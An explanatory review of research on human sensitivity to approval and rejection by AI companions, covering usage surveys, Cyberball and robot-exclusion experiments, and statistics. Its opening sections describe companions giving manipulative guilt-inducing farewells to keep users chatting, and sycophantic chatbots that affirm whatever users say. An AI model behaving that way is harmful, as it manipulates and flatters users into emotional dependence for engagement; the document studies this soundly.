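# Human vulnerability to approval and rejection from AI companions

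## Approval, rejection and why a machine's opinion can matter

An AI companion is a conversational AI designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are examples, and a general chatbot such as ChatGPT becomes one when someone regularly confides in it. Suppose a user tells her companion that she is going to bed, and it replies that it hates being alone and asks her to stay a little longer. She may feel guilty and stay, even though she knows that nobody is waiting for her.

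A reply like that is a manipulative farewell, an emotionally loaded answer to a goodbye that works to keep the user in the conversation. It draws on people's tendency to care what a machine appears to think of them, which psychologists have studied since well before chatbots could hold a conversation. This tendency has commercial value because companion companies track engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages or return visits. It can also do harm. Some users develop emotional dependence, which means they rely on an AI for comfort or self-worth so much that its absence causes distress or their other relationships suffer.

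### How many people use AI companions

Estimates for American adults run from 4% to 35%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. The narrowest question gives the lowest figure. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Young adults are more likely to do both. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts companionship use at 7% for people under 30 and 1% for those over 65, and use for emotional support or advice at 20% and 2%.

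Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of adult internet users as "companion users", but this includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Two-thirds of these users had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. A fifth of 27% is a little over 5% of internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys differ much less than their headline figures suggest. The outlier is Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), in which 35% of 1,000 adults said in May that they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure unless many respondents were thinking of ordinary chatbots, or of an app they had opened a few times and stopped using.

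The same problem affects the figures for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) is the source of the most widely circulated figure, that 72% of American teens had used an AI companion at least once. It also found that 52% used one a few times a month or more. The questionnaire's definition included ChatGPT or Claude if respondents used it as a companion. In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center instead asked teens about specific uses; 12% said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% said they had used one for casual conversation (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

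Younger children confide in chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group said AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. Only 5% of all the children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person, but 14% of those who often felt lonely would.

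The broadest international figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion. In most countries, these users were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as good or bad. They were also lonelier than other respondents, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use led to loneliness, or something else led to both.

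### What counts as approval and what counts as rejection

Approval here means any signal from an AI that it likes, agrees with or thinks well of the user or the user's actions. Rejection means any signal that the AI does not want, accept or value the user. Rejection includes both explicit refusal of contact and ostracism, which means being ignored and left out, whether or not the person is told. Several events that upset users fit neither definition, as the examples below show.

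| Event | Example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or agreement | A user describes a quarrel with her sister, and the companion replies that she was right to walk out | Approval |
| Being ignored | In a group chat, the companion answers everyone's messages except one user's | Rejection, in the form of ostracism |
| Explicit rejection | The companion writes that it does not want to talk to the user any more | Rejection |
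| Criticism | The companion replies that the remark to the sister was cruel | Only felt as rejection, unless it condemns the person as well as the act |
| Refusal of a request | The companion declines to continue a sexual roleplay | Only felt as rejection |
| Loss through a product change | An update turns an affectionate companion cool, or the company closes the service | Only felt as rejection |
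| Acting hurt at a goodbye | The companion replies that it will be miserable until the user returns | Approval on its face, which works as pressure |

A refusal concerns a task, and a product change is a company's decision about all its customers, so neither is a judgment of the individual user. But the user encounters both in the same chat window, in the same voice that called her wonderful the day before, and probably sometimes takes them personally. When a companion acts hurt at a goodbye, it expresses a wish for the user to stay, which is a form of approval, but it also casts the user as the one doing the rejecting.

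Approval becomes sycophancy when it goes beyond what the case warrants, which is hard to measure because someone has to decide what is warranted. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying active affirmation. It compares a chatbot that agreed with and supported whatever view the user brought with one that stayed impartial and laid out several perspectives. This type of experiment can show how steady agreement affects people, but not whether they deserved it.

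In ordinary use, approval is common and open rejection is rare. Among the companion users surveyed by Elon University (2026), 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said their bot at times agrees with them too much. After a conversation, 17% often or sometimes felt judged, and 4% said the bot at times hurts their feelings. A larger share, 38%, would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Since most of this group use chatbots partly for fun, the shares are probably higher among people who treat a companion as a partner or close friend, but the survey has no separate figures for them.

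### Why rejection hurts

Most of the theories that researchers now test on chatbots began as accounts of how people treat each other. In 1995 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that belonging is a need, not just a preference, and that people who lack it become physically and mentally ill. Meeting this need, they argued, takes regular and mostly pleasant contact with a few others, in lasting relationships where each cares about the other's welfare. Read strictly, their theory implies that rejection by a machine is harmless, because software that cares about nobody cannot provide belonging or take it away. But in the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and for them a rejection would seem to take away the kind of belonging Baumeister and Leary described.

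Leary went on to propose that self-esteem is a gauge of acceptance, which he called the sociometer. He thought self-esteem matters because it tracks how much other people value their relationship with the person, just as a fuel gauge matters because it shows how much fuel is left. A drop in self-esteem feels bad, which prompts the person to repair the relationship before losing it.

The predicted effect of a chatbot's approval or rejection depends on what self-esteem responds to. If it responds to bare cues, such as a warm or curt phrase, then praise from a chatbot should raise it and a snub should lower it, whatever the person knows about the source. If it responds to the person's beliefs about her standing with other people, the chatbot's opinion should have little effect, since it gives her no information about that standing. A possible exception is someone who thinks of a chatbot as a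 distillation of what people in general have written, because she may take its criticism as a fair sample of what people in general would think of her.

Kipling Williams's need-threat model is the theory most directly relevant to machines, because much of the research behind it uses a computer game. Williams traces the idea to an afternoon in the mid-1980s, when two strangers in a park drew him into a game of Frisbee and then stopped throwing to him for no apparent reason. He later recreated this as Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game in which the other players throw to the participant once or twice and then never again.

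In Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, Williams explains why a few minutes of this should matter to anyone. Ostracism, on this view, threatens four basic needs together:

- *belonging*, because total exclusion cuts every tie, whereas even a fight leaves two people connected;
- *self-esteem*, because exclusion implies that the person did something wrong, and silence leaves her to guess what;
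- *control*, because nothing she does gets a response;
- *meaningful existence*, because she feels invisible.

A companion that stops answering should therefore hurt more than one that criticises. The model also explains how people react. Many try harder to please, agreeing and cooperating with whoever might include them. Others lash out, which restores some control and gets them noticed.

The reaction has two stages. In the first, reflexive stage, pain comes quickly and is about equally strong for everyone. Williams gives an evolutionary explanation, that a social animal shut out by its group usually dies, so an alarm that goes off too easily is safer than one that goes off too late. In the second, reflective stage, the person thinks about who left her out and why, and her reaction depends more on circumstances and temperament. Socially anxious people, for example, take longer to recover.

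When people know they are dealing with a machine, the model predicts that this knowledge will not protect them at first but will give some protection later, once they have had time to reflect that only a program was involved. Williams writes that telling Cyberball players that a computer is excluding them does not relieve the pain, which supports the first prediction. The second matters more for a companion of many months, but the model offers less guidance there. Reflecting that it was only a program can easily console a player who met the program five minutes ago, but it may not console someone who has spent half a year treating the program as more than that.

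### Does it matter that the rejecter is a machine?

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people apply human social rules to machines that show even minimal social cues, such as using language or taking turns. Researchers call this hypothesis "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass argued that people follow these rules out of habit, before asking whether they apply, even though their participants would have denied that a computer has feelings. If so, a chatbot's rejection should hurt about as much as a person's, and knowing that it comes from a machine should help little, because the hurt doesn't depend on a mistaken belief about the machine.

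The main rival is the threshold model of social influence, which Jim Blascovich and colleagues developed for virtual reality and which gives belief a larger role. In this model, whether a figure on a screen affects someone socially depends on how realistically it behaves and whether she believes a human is controlling it. The more strongly she believes that, the less realistic the behaviour has to be. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) summarise the model in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. When the behaviour is equally realistic, people's deliberate reactions are stronger to a supposed human than to a machine, but their automatic, low-level reactions are the same. Rejection by a known machine should therefore cause an immediate automatic reaction, but the person should not dwell on it much afterwards. If realism can make up for disbelief,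 a companion that converses well enough might also trigger deliberate reactions in a user who knows it is a machine, though the model's designers could not have tested this on a language model in 2002.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human, and people differ a good deal in how much they do it. The difference depends partly on the machine's looks and conversational ability, and partly on the user. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, review evidence that social need increases the tendency. In one experiment, participants who were told that they were the type to end up alone later ascribed more mind to machines.

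Loneliness may not be the right measure of that need. Chronically lonely people sometimes withdraw and stop looking for connection anywhere, and in one study that Guingrich and Graziano cite, attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. A machine's rejection should hurt in proportion to the mind that the user sees behind it, and the users who most want company tend to see the most, so rejection should hurt them most. Knowing that the companion is a machine helps only if it weakens the impression of a mind, and it may not. One of Elon's respondents wrote that AI does not care about them, but that it "is good at making me feel like it does".

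Showing that people dislike being snubbed by a computer cannot settle which theory is right, because all of them allow for some immediate hurt. Researchers can distinguish the theories by presenting the same rejection as coming from a human or a machine, measuring the reaction immediately and again later, and recording how much of a mind each participant saw in the rejecter.

Broader evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which pooled 468 effects from 146 studies comparing one-to-one interactions with human and artificial partners that performed equally well. People treated artificial partners as morally lesser beings. They shared less with them in money games, felt less guilt towards them, and credited them with less agency and less responsibility for outcomes. Yet they disclosed as much about themselves to machines as to humans, rated the rapport about as highly, and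 were about as willing to interact again.

That pattern suggests that people can get much the same experience from a machine as from a person while thinking less of the machine. It fits neither the strong form of "computers are social actors" nor the view that machines have no emotional effect on people. For rejection, the most relevant measure is how pleasant or unpleasant participants felt, and the review is less conclusive about this. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between human and artificial partners, but a second, Bayesian analysis, which can directly weigh evidence for "no difference", was ambiguous.

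In the meta-analysis, artificial partners were less likeable than humans in games and service encounters, but not reliably so in interactions centred on communication, which most resemble using a companion app. However, the studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and many of the artificial partners were scripted programs or hidden humans posing as machines. The meta-analysis also does not separately examine partners who reject the participant, or partners whom the participant has known for months.

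### How to read the studies

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers did to them. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health, but if the Replika group had ended up lonelier, the chatting would have been the likely cause. A survey does not assign people by chance, which is why Gallup's researchers would not say what their loneliness finding meant. The drawback of the experiment is that participants are paid to use a companion, and they may care less about its opinion than people who sought one out.

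Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results. It stops researchers from running twenty comparisons and reporting only the one that worked. Guingrich and Graziano preregistered seven hypotheses, including that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the word games. Researchers can also preregister a measure as exploratory, so readers know to treat a finding on it as a lead to follow up.

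A result is "statistically significant" when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. This says little about size, because a big enough sample makes even a trivial difference significant. For size, researchers report an effect size, most often *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / spread of scores within the groups

In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale, and users of a neutral chatbot rated theirs at 5.70. Dividing the 0.19-point gap by the standard deviation, which was just under one point, gives an effect size (*d*) of 0.20. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user of the neutral chatbot was more satisfied than about 58% of users of the sycophantic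 chatbot, compared with 50% if there were no difference and 79% if *d* were 0.8. An effect of 0.2 would be hard to notice in any one person, though it could still add up across millions of users.

Mediation analysis tests whether one thing affects another through a third. Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger desire to connect anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and that those who anthropomorphised it more reported that it had a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. These results are consistent with the desire to connect increasing anthropomorphism, which in turn increases the impact, but they cannot establish that this happened. The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but not the desire to connect or the tendency to anthropomorphise, so some other trait, perhaps a general readiness to find experiences meaningful, could explain all three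 answers. The impact score also left out whether the impact was good or bad, so a participant who thought Replika had helped her friendships scored the same as one who thought, equally strongly, that it had harmed them.

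## Experiments in which a computer leaves people out

Much of the evidence on exclusion by a machine comes from Cyberball, a ball-tossing game that Kipling Williams developed. The game is useful because researchers can change how often participants receive the ball and who they think is throwing it, while holding everything else constant.

### One round of the game

Williams (2007), in *Ostracism*, describes an experiment in which participants read that the study concerns mental visualisation and that they will warm up by playing an online ball-tossing game with two people connected from elsewhere. In fact, a computer program controls both of the other players. The participants also read that it doesn't matter who throws or catches, and that they should simply use the game to picture the other players, the setting and even the temperature. These instructions keep them from concluding, when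 the ball no longer comes to them, that they are doing badly in the experiment.

A participant who has the ball clicks on the player she wants to throw it to. *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat* used a typical version with 30 throws. Participants in the inclusion round caught the ball ten times. In the exclusion round they caught it twice, once from each of the other two players, who then threw only to each other until the game ended. Nobody tells an excluded player that she is out, or why, so the game tests ostracism rather than explicit rejection.

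The participant then fills out a questionnaire on the four basic needs and usually on mood. Questions about how she felt during the game are meant to measure her reflexive reaction, and questions about how she feels now are meant to measure her reflective one. Some researchers also measure behaviour, such as how much she gives to charity or how loud a blast of noise she delivers to someone else.

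People feel worse the more they are left out. In one of the first Cyberball experiments, Williams found that people who got two early throws and then nothing felt worse than people who got a sixth of the throws, who felt worse than those who got their fair share.

*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest, Wicherts and Williams, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. It compared excluded and included players on the first measure each study took after the game. The average effect size (*d*) was 1.36, far above the 0.8 that counts as large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average included player was better off than about 91% of excluded players. The effect was 2.05 in 19 studies that used the standard short game and asked about needs straight away.

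The effect of being left out also shrinks quickly, falling to 0.76 on the last measure in each study, taken on average less than five minutes after the game. Results varied widely, and 93% of the variation on the first measure came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Hartgerink and colleagues could not trace these differences to the players' age, gender or country, though the samples were mostly young and almost entirely Western.

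### When players know it is a computer

In most of these studies, researchers told participants that they were playing with people. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) tested how far they could weaken the experience of being left out before it stopped hurting. They began by telling some participants that they were playing with a computer.

In Study 1, some of the 62 participants believed they were playing a game with two humans, and others believed they were playing against a computer. Within each group, some got their share of throws and some did not. Exclusion lowered reported belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence to a comparable degree in both groups.

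A player might still suspect a computer of choosing to leave her out, or at least react as if it had. In Study 2, which had 77 participants, the researchers therefore told some players that the others, whether human or computer, were following a script that dictated every throw. This removed the remaining reason to take exclusion personally, because neither a human nor a computer following a script chooses where to throw. Exclusion remained about as unpleasant as before.

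In the data that Hartgerink and colleagues extracted, exclusion had a substantial effect on the first measure, 1.63 in Study 1 and 1.75 in Study 2, somewhat above the average for all 120 studies. Zadro, Williams and Richardson concluded that people have a primitive, automatic sensitivity to "even the slightest hint of social exclusion".

Their evidence that exclusion by a computer hurts is strong, but their evidence that it hurts as much as exclusion by people is weaker, because testing that claim takes many more participants. A few dozen people are enough to detect an effect of 1.6. Finding out whether the effect is a little smaller when the source is a computer requires comparing one difference with another, and Study 1 had only about fifteen people in each of its four groups. Hartgerink and colleagues calculated that Cyberball experiments of this kind, which averaged 110 participants,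 had only an 8% chance of detecting a typical-sized influence of a second factor on the last measure. They estimated that 2,186 participants would be needed.

In Study 1, whether the source was a human or a computer may also have mattered more as the session went on. The effect of exclusion differed between the two versions by only 0.11 on the first measure, but by 1.12 on the last. The groups were too small for either number to be precise, and the two measures may have assessed different things, but the larger difference is a reason not to read "comparable" as "identical throughout".

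### How a study can support "no difference"

An ordinary significance test cannot show that there is no difference, because a non-significant result could instead mean that the researchers tested too few people to detect one.

A Bayesian analysis instead compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. One is that the difference is exactly zero. The other is that there is some difference, and the researcher has to state in advance which sizes are plausible. The ratio of the two is the Bayes factor:

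Bayes factor for no difference = probability of the data if there is no difference / probability of the data if there is a difference

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a researcher compares people excluded by a human with people excluded by a computer and finds a tiny gap of *d* = 0.05. Suppose also that the rival hypothesis predicts a gap of roughly half a standard deviation or less, in either direction.

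| People per group | Ordinary test (*p*-value) | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | about 2.1 |
| 500 | 0.43 | about 5.9 |

The ordinary test gives "not significant" in both studies, and the larger study's result looks slightly less supportive of no difference. But the Bayes factor in favor of no difference rises from about 2, which most statisticians would call weak support, to about 6, which they would call moderate. A gap of almost zero among 1,000 people fits poorly with a hypothesis that allowed for gaps of half a standard deviation. The Bayes factor supports no difference only relative to that hypothesis, so a very small difference could still exist.

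*Social pain by non-social agents* (Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder, 2022) compared exclusion by humans with exclusion by computers in four studies with 1,048 participants. The studies used three methods of exclusion so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities of one game. Bayesian analyses consistently favoured the hypothesis that, in the reflexive stage, exclusion threatened people's needs equally whether it came from a human or a computer.

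Participants' reactions in the reflective stage also did not depend on whether a person or a computer had excluded them, and they punished the computer much as they punished a person. The punishment is the more surprising result, because it cannot teach a program a lesson or make it sorry. A player who was reasoning about the situation would have little reason to punish a computer. The result fits Williams's idea that lashing out restores a sense of control, which it might do whether or not the target can feel anything.

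Jauch and colleagues also identified anthropomorphism as part of the explanation for the similarity. If they are right, people react alike to exclusion by computers and by humans partly because they see something human in the computer, and not just because exclusion hurts regardless of who or what does it.

### What people do afterwards

The main evidence on the other side comes from virtual reality, where participants can share a space with the players who ignore them. In *Real-life prosocial behavior decreases after being socially excluded by avatars, not agents*, Kothgassner, Griesinger and colleagues (2017) had 45 students play Cyberball with virtual characters. Some students believed that a real person controlled each character (an avatar), while others knew that a computer did (an agent). The researchers then observed how the students behaved towards a real person in a helping task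 and when choosing where to sit.

Exclusion by avatars and exclusion by agents threatened the students' needs equally, and excluded students sat further away from the real person in both cases. Kothgassner and colleagues also found that students excluded by avatars were sadder and less helpful than those included by avatars, but they did not find this difference with agents. In MedUni Vienna's *Social exclusion in virtual realities has a negative social and emotional impact* (2017), Anna Felnhofer, one of the researchers, suggests that students protected themselves by attributing the agents' behaviour to something like a computer error, which is harder to do when a person excludes them.

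These results match the threshold model of social influence, which predicts the same automatic reaction to agents and avatars, but a stronger considered reaction to avatars because people believe they are human. However, the 45 students were split into four groups of only about eleven each. Helping dropped significantly after exclusion by avatars and not after exclusion by agents, but the difference between avatars and agents may not itself be significant. Groups this small can easily produce one significant result and one nonsignificant result by chance.

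A later experiment by some of the same researchers makes chance a less likely explanation. In *Virtual and real-life ostracism and its impact on a subsequent acute stressor*, Kothgassner, Goreis and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 84 women to play face to face, with avatars or with agents, then gave them all a stressful task in front of real evaluators. Exclusion again threatened needs whatever the source, but the stress hormone cortisol was elevated only in women excluded by real people or avatars. With fourteen women per group, this is not conclusive either, but it is a second sign, this time not based on a questionnaire, that knowing the source is a computer limits the later effects of exclusion.

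Jauch and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference even in later reactions. Their sample was more than twenty times as large as the 2017 one, which is a good reason to trust them more on what they measured. But they measured whether people punished whoever had excluded them, while the 2017 study measured whether people would help a stranger. On present evidence, the best reading seems to be that a person may be as angry with a computer as with a human for excluding her, yet not treat the next person she meets any worse because of it. If so, a snub from a companion app could make a user like the app less without necessarily making her colder towards people.

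### Is the sensitivity automatic?

Zadro, Williams and Richardson's claim that people are automatically sensitive to exclusion has strong support beyond the comparison of human and computer players. Williams's review describes experiments in which exclusion hurt players even when they had good reason not to mind it. Being ignored hurt Australians no less when the other players were supposedly Ku Klux Klan sympathisers. Exclusion also distressed players who lost 50 cents each time they caught the ball, and players in a version where the ball was a bomb that was going to explode.

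In a brain-scanning experiment in the same review, participants first watched the other two play because they believed their own computer was not yet connected, so nobody was excluding them. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that is active during physical pain, still became more active, as it did later when the others left them out on purpose. A second region, which helps to dampen pain, responded only to the deliberate exclusion. Williams acknowledges, however, that the first region also responds to other kinds of discrepancies, so its activity is not proof of pain.

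The meta-analysis gives less support to the claim that the first reaction is a pure reflex, which circumstances should hardly change. Across 52 experiments that varied a second factor as well as exclusion, Hartgerink and colleagues found that such factors altered the first reaction at least as much as the last one. Williams had predicted that they would have more influence later. That pattern appeared in some subsets of the studies that measured the four needs but not in others, and one of the subsets that showed it contained only three studies with a later measure. Hartgerink and colleagues, who included Williams, concluded that the model needed amending to allow for differences in the first reaction too.

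Exclusion by a computer does not always cause distress. Williams reports that when he and a colleague, Law, removed the human features from a Cyberball-like game and dropped the instruction to visualise the players, exclusion distressed only the participants who spontaneously began to think of the moving objects as agents with a will. Zadro, Williams and Richardson showed that people can react to exclusion without believing that a person is there, but the reaction does seem to need something that looks or acts enough like a person to make them think of one. This fits what Jauch and colleagues found about anthropomorphism. It also fits *Who Ignores You Matters*, an experiment with physical co-workers in which exclusion hurt most when it came from a human and least when it came from an industrial robot.

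There is also slight evidence that the tendency is partly learned. In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk had 244 people play alongside an AI agent while another human either played fairly or left the agent out. Participants tended to compensate by throwing to the excluded agent, even though they knew it was an AI. This tendency was weaker among younger people. Sympathy for an excluded machine differs from hurt at being excluded by one, but there is no obvious reason for an evolved reflex to be weaker in people who grew up with computers.

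These experiments suggest that people would react more strongly to rejection by an AI companion than to exclusion in Cyberball. The game's figures only throw a ball, yet that is apparently enough to make players feel left out. A companion has a name, remembers birthdays and talks in the first person, so a user needs little imagination to see it as an agent.

### From a ball game to a companion

That argument assumes that what happens in a laboratory game also happens in a relationship with an app, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

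Most of the evidence comes from people's own accounts of their inner state, which made up 84% of first measures in the meta-analysis. Hartgerink and colleagues note that nobody has properly validated the questionnaires on the four needs. A player who is asked whether she felt excluded, just after two minutes without the ball, can guess what the researcher expects. Measures of how people treat others show a smaller effect. The punishment in Jauch and colleagues' studies and the seating distances in Vienna also suggest that the questionnaires measure something real.

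Rubo and Munsch (2024), in *Social stress in an interaction with artificial agents in virtual reality*, had 80 people play Cyberball with lifelike agents and did not pretend that humans controlled them. Exclusion moderately raised reported stress and worsened mood, but did not change heart rate, pupil size or where people looked. They took this as a reason to question Cyberball as a model of real-life ostracism. But the study had no comparison group who believed the other players were human, so the results could equally mean that exclusion by a known machine is unpleasant without being physically stressful.

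These experiments also cover only short periods. Only two of the 120 studies in the meta-analysis had a game of more than about five minutes, and in some experiments players recovered fully within ten minutes. In one study, though, socially anxious people had still not recovered after 45 minutes. Williams's model has a further stage, resignation, in which people become helpless and depressed after months or years of ostracism, but no ethics committee would let a researcher cause that. In *Ostracism in Everyday Life*, Büttner, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to report ostracism as it occurred in their daily lives. Companion users could keep the same kind of record of the times their app ignored them, which would be more informative than another Cyberball experiment.

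The players in these games also have no history with whoever leaves them out, unlike someone snubbed by a companion of six months. The nearest evidence does not show that such a history makes rejection hurt more, at least in the first few minutes. In a doctoral thesis, Pharo (2012) found that people reported equal hurt whether strangers or close friends had ostracised them. History may not affect the first reaction, or Cyberball may hurt so reliably that a questionnaire cannot register any more hurt. Either way, the finding is little guide to the days afterwards, when a user who has lost a confidant has more to think about than someone left out of a game. Reviewing people's social responses to computers more broadly in *Mobile Health Interventions*, Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019) also judged it unclear how far those responses carry over into long-term relationships.

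A subtler objection is that Cyberball measures surprise. Players expect about a third of the throws, and the game breaks that expectation without explanation. Brain recordings partly support this objection. According to *Processing of social exclusion in a strict hierarchy*, a signal called the P3 grows when a player goes from being included to being excluded, but not when extra players join at the same moment, which gives her an innocent reason for getting the ball less. In *Violated Expectations in the Cyberball Paradigm*, Schuck, Niedeggen and Kerschreiter (2018) describe a model in which how much a player expects to participate depends partly on whether her figure is high or low on the screen.

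Surprise can't fully explain the distress of being left out if the game without human features caused none, because the ball presumably stopped coming there too. And if expectations do explain much of the distress, AI companions look more hazardous, because a user who has received a warm answer within seconds several hundred times in a row has learned to expect one.

A bigger mismatch is that Cyberball has a third player. The participant watches two others carry on without her, whereas most companions talk to one user at a time, so she sees nobody else getting the attention. Williams reports that exclusion from a text-message conversation causes distress, which is closer to a chat window, but the people in that study were not texting a machine. Cyberball is a fair model of a group chat in which the companion answers everyone else, but a poorer model of an app that stops replying, because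 the user may well blame her internet connection.

Finally, participants may not believe the cover story. *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism* found that players were more inclined to think their co-players were computer-generated when those co-players excluded them. If many people in the "human" group of a human-computer comparison suspect they are playing with a program, the two groups have similar beliefs about who is excluding them, which would help explain why they react alike.

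The doubt weakens the claim that being excluded by a computer hurts as much as being excluded by a person. It has much less effect on the claim that being excluded by a computer hurts at all, because that claim rests on comparing excluded and included players who all know they are playing with a computer. This is the relevant comparison for users of companion apps, who also know they are talking to a machine.

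## Experiments in which robots and chatbots reject or criticise people

Cyberball players have to infer that the others are leaving them out, but an AI companion can reject someone in words. The closest laboratory match to this is *The bionic blues* (Nash, Lea and colleagues, 2018), in which participants played the game Connect 4 against a human-sized robot. Afterwards the robot told some participants that it would like to see them again, told others that it would not, and did not mention a future meeting to a third group.

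The robot made only one remark to each participant it accepted or rejected. The rejected participants reported lower self-esteem than either of the other groups, but those the robot wanted to see again reported no higher self-esteem than those who heard nothing.

There are at least two plausible explanations for this asymmetry. If self-esteem works like Leary's fuel gauge, it should change more when acceptance is running out than when there is already plenty. Or the participants may have assumed that the robot was friendly, as people do with most products, so its friendly remarks told them nothing new. The second explanation would be worrying for companion users, because they have far more reason than a first-time player to assume that a machine is friendly.

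The evidence that rejection lowers self-esteem is stronger than the evidence that approval has a smaller effect. The experiment tested approval with a single polite sentence, whereas AI companions express approval daily, often in much stronger terms. It also didn't include rejection by a person, so it cannot show whether that would have hurt more. Self-esteem was measured after a single encounter, which provides little evidence of how long the drop lasts.

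Nash and colleagues also asked participants about their attitudes to robots in general. Rejection did not make them more negative about robots or more opposed to using robots in everyday life. They seem to have taken the rejection as information about themselves, or at most about that one robot.

### Being left out by a lamp

Unlike the person-sized, talking robot in that experiment, the two robots in *Excluded by Robots* (Erel, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) were small and could not talk. One resembled a desk lamp and the other was a ball that rolled around on a dome. Each of 36 young adults sat at a round table with them and pressed a button to send a real ball to either robot. A magnet on a hidden arm moved the ball, and the robots turned to follow it so that they seemed to be tossing it. Each participant received 10%, 33% or 75% of the 39 tosses, which took about five minutes in total.

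Participants who got 10% of the tosses reported less belonging, less control and a less meaningful existence than those who got a fair share. They were also in a worse mood and liked the robots less. In interviews, 11 of the 12 described being excluded. One thought "maybe something is wrong with me". Another began telling herself that these were robots and everything they did was rational, but noticed that she was having feelings about it anyway. Seven of the 12 expressed similar surprise at their reactions. Williams's model predicts that reflecting on the source of the exclusion will help people recover, but some participants began doing this during the game and got little relief.

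Erel and colleagues added a test that is harder to fake than a questionnaire. People usually take longer to recognise a negative word as a word than a neutral one, but the delay disappears if the negative word relates to something that has just happened to them. Participants who had received at least their share of passes showed the usual delay for words such as "invisible", but excluded participants did not. With 12 people in each group, this result is only suggestive, but it makes it less likely that the excluded participants were just giving the researchers the answers they expected.

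The self-esteem results are the reverse of those from the Connect 4 experiment. Exclusion did not significantly lower self-esteem, but receiving 75% of the tosses raised it above the level found with a fair share. Part of this conflict may be due to chance, because a moderate drop can easily go undetected in groups of 12, and the rise was only just significant. The experiments also treated people differently. The Connect 4 robot judged the participant, whereas the lamp only looked elsewhere. Receiving 75% of the tosses is also favouritism, which is a stronger signal than the Connect 4 robot's polite wish to meet again.

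*Emotional Responses to Exclusionary Behaviors in Intelligent Embodied Augmented Reality Agents* (Apostolou, Milata and colleagues, 2024) uses as its benchmark a 2009 meta-analysis of 192 studies of rejection by humans, which found that rejection worsens people's emotional state but does not lower their self-esteem. This is closer to the lamp result than to the Connect 4 result, which needs to be replicated before anyone treats damage to self-esteem as the typical effect of a machine's rejection. The evidence that such rejection worsens mood and weakens the sense of belonging is stronger.

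A robot that favours one person over another can also affect how people get on with each other. Erel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robotic arm handed out blocks to two people building a tower together. When the arm gave one of them more blocks, the towers were shorter and participants were less satisfied with their human partner. This finding complicates the hopeful reading of the virtual-reality studies, in which people left out by a computer did not treat the next person they met any worse. The effect would matter most for a companion in a group chat, where one friend can see another getting warmer replies.

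### How much exclusion people notice

Most experiments compare a fair share of attention with almost none, but real neglect comes in degrees. Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Attention*, looked for the point at which people start to feel it. They invited 35 international students, five at a time, to practise a German job interview with Ameca, a humanoid robot with an expressive face. Ameca asked eight questions and chose whom to address with a gaze-tracking program that favoured some positions in the line over others. The researchers measured each student's exclusion from video:

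exclusion = 1 − (questions and responses directed to the student / questions and responses directed to everyone)

In a group of five, a student who gets an equal share of the robot's attention has a score of 0.80. Students' feeling of being ignored rose more sharply once the score passed 0.894, where a student gets about 11% of the robot's attention instead of 20%, or roughly half of a fair share. Arlinghaus and colleagues describe this as tolerating about 10% more exclusion, which makes people sound more sensitive than they were.

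The students who felt ignored also reported that their basic needs were less satisfied. Need satisfaction was more strongly linked to feeling ignored than to the attention students actually received, so neglect they didn't notice seems to have had little effect. But the researchers did not randomly assign attention. It depended on where students chose to stand, so differences between the students could explain part of the pattern. The threshold of half a fair share of attention is also very imprecise, because it was estimated from 35 people. It is a reasonable first guess for a group conversation, but it has no obvious equivalent in a private chat, where the user expects all of the attention.

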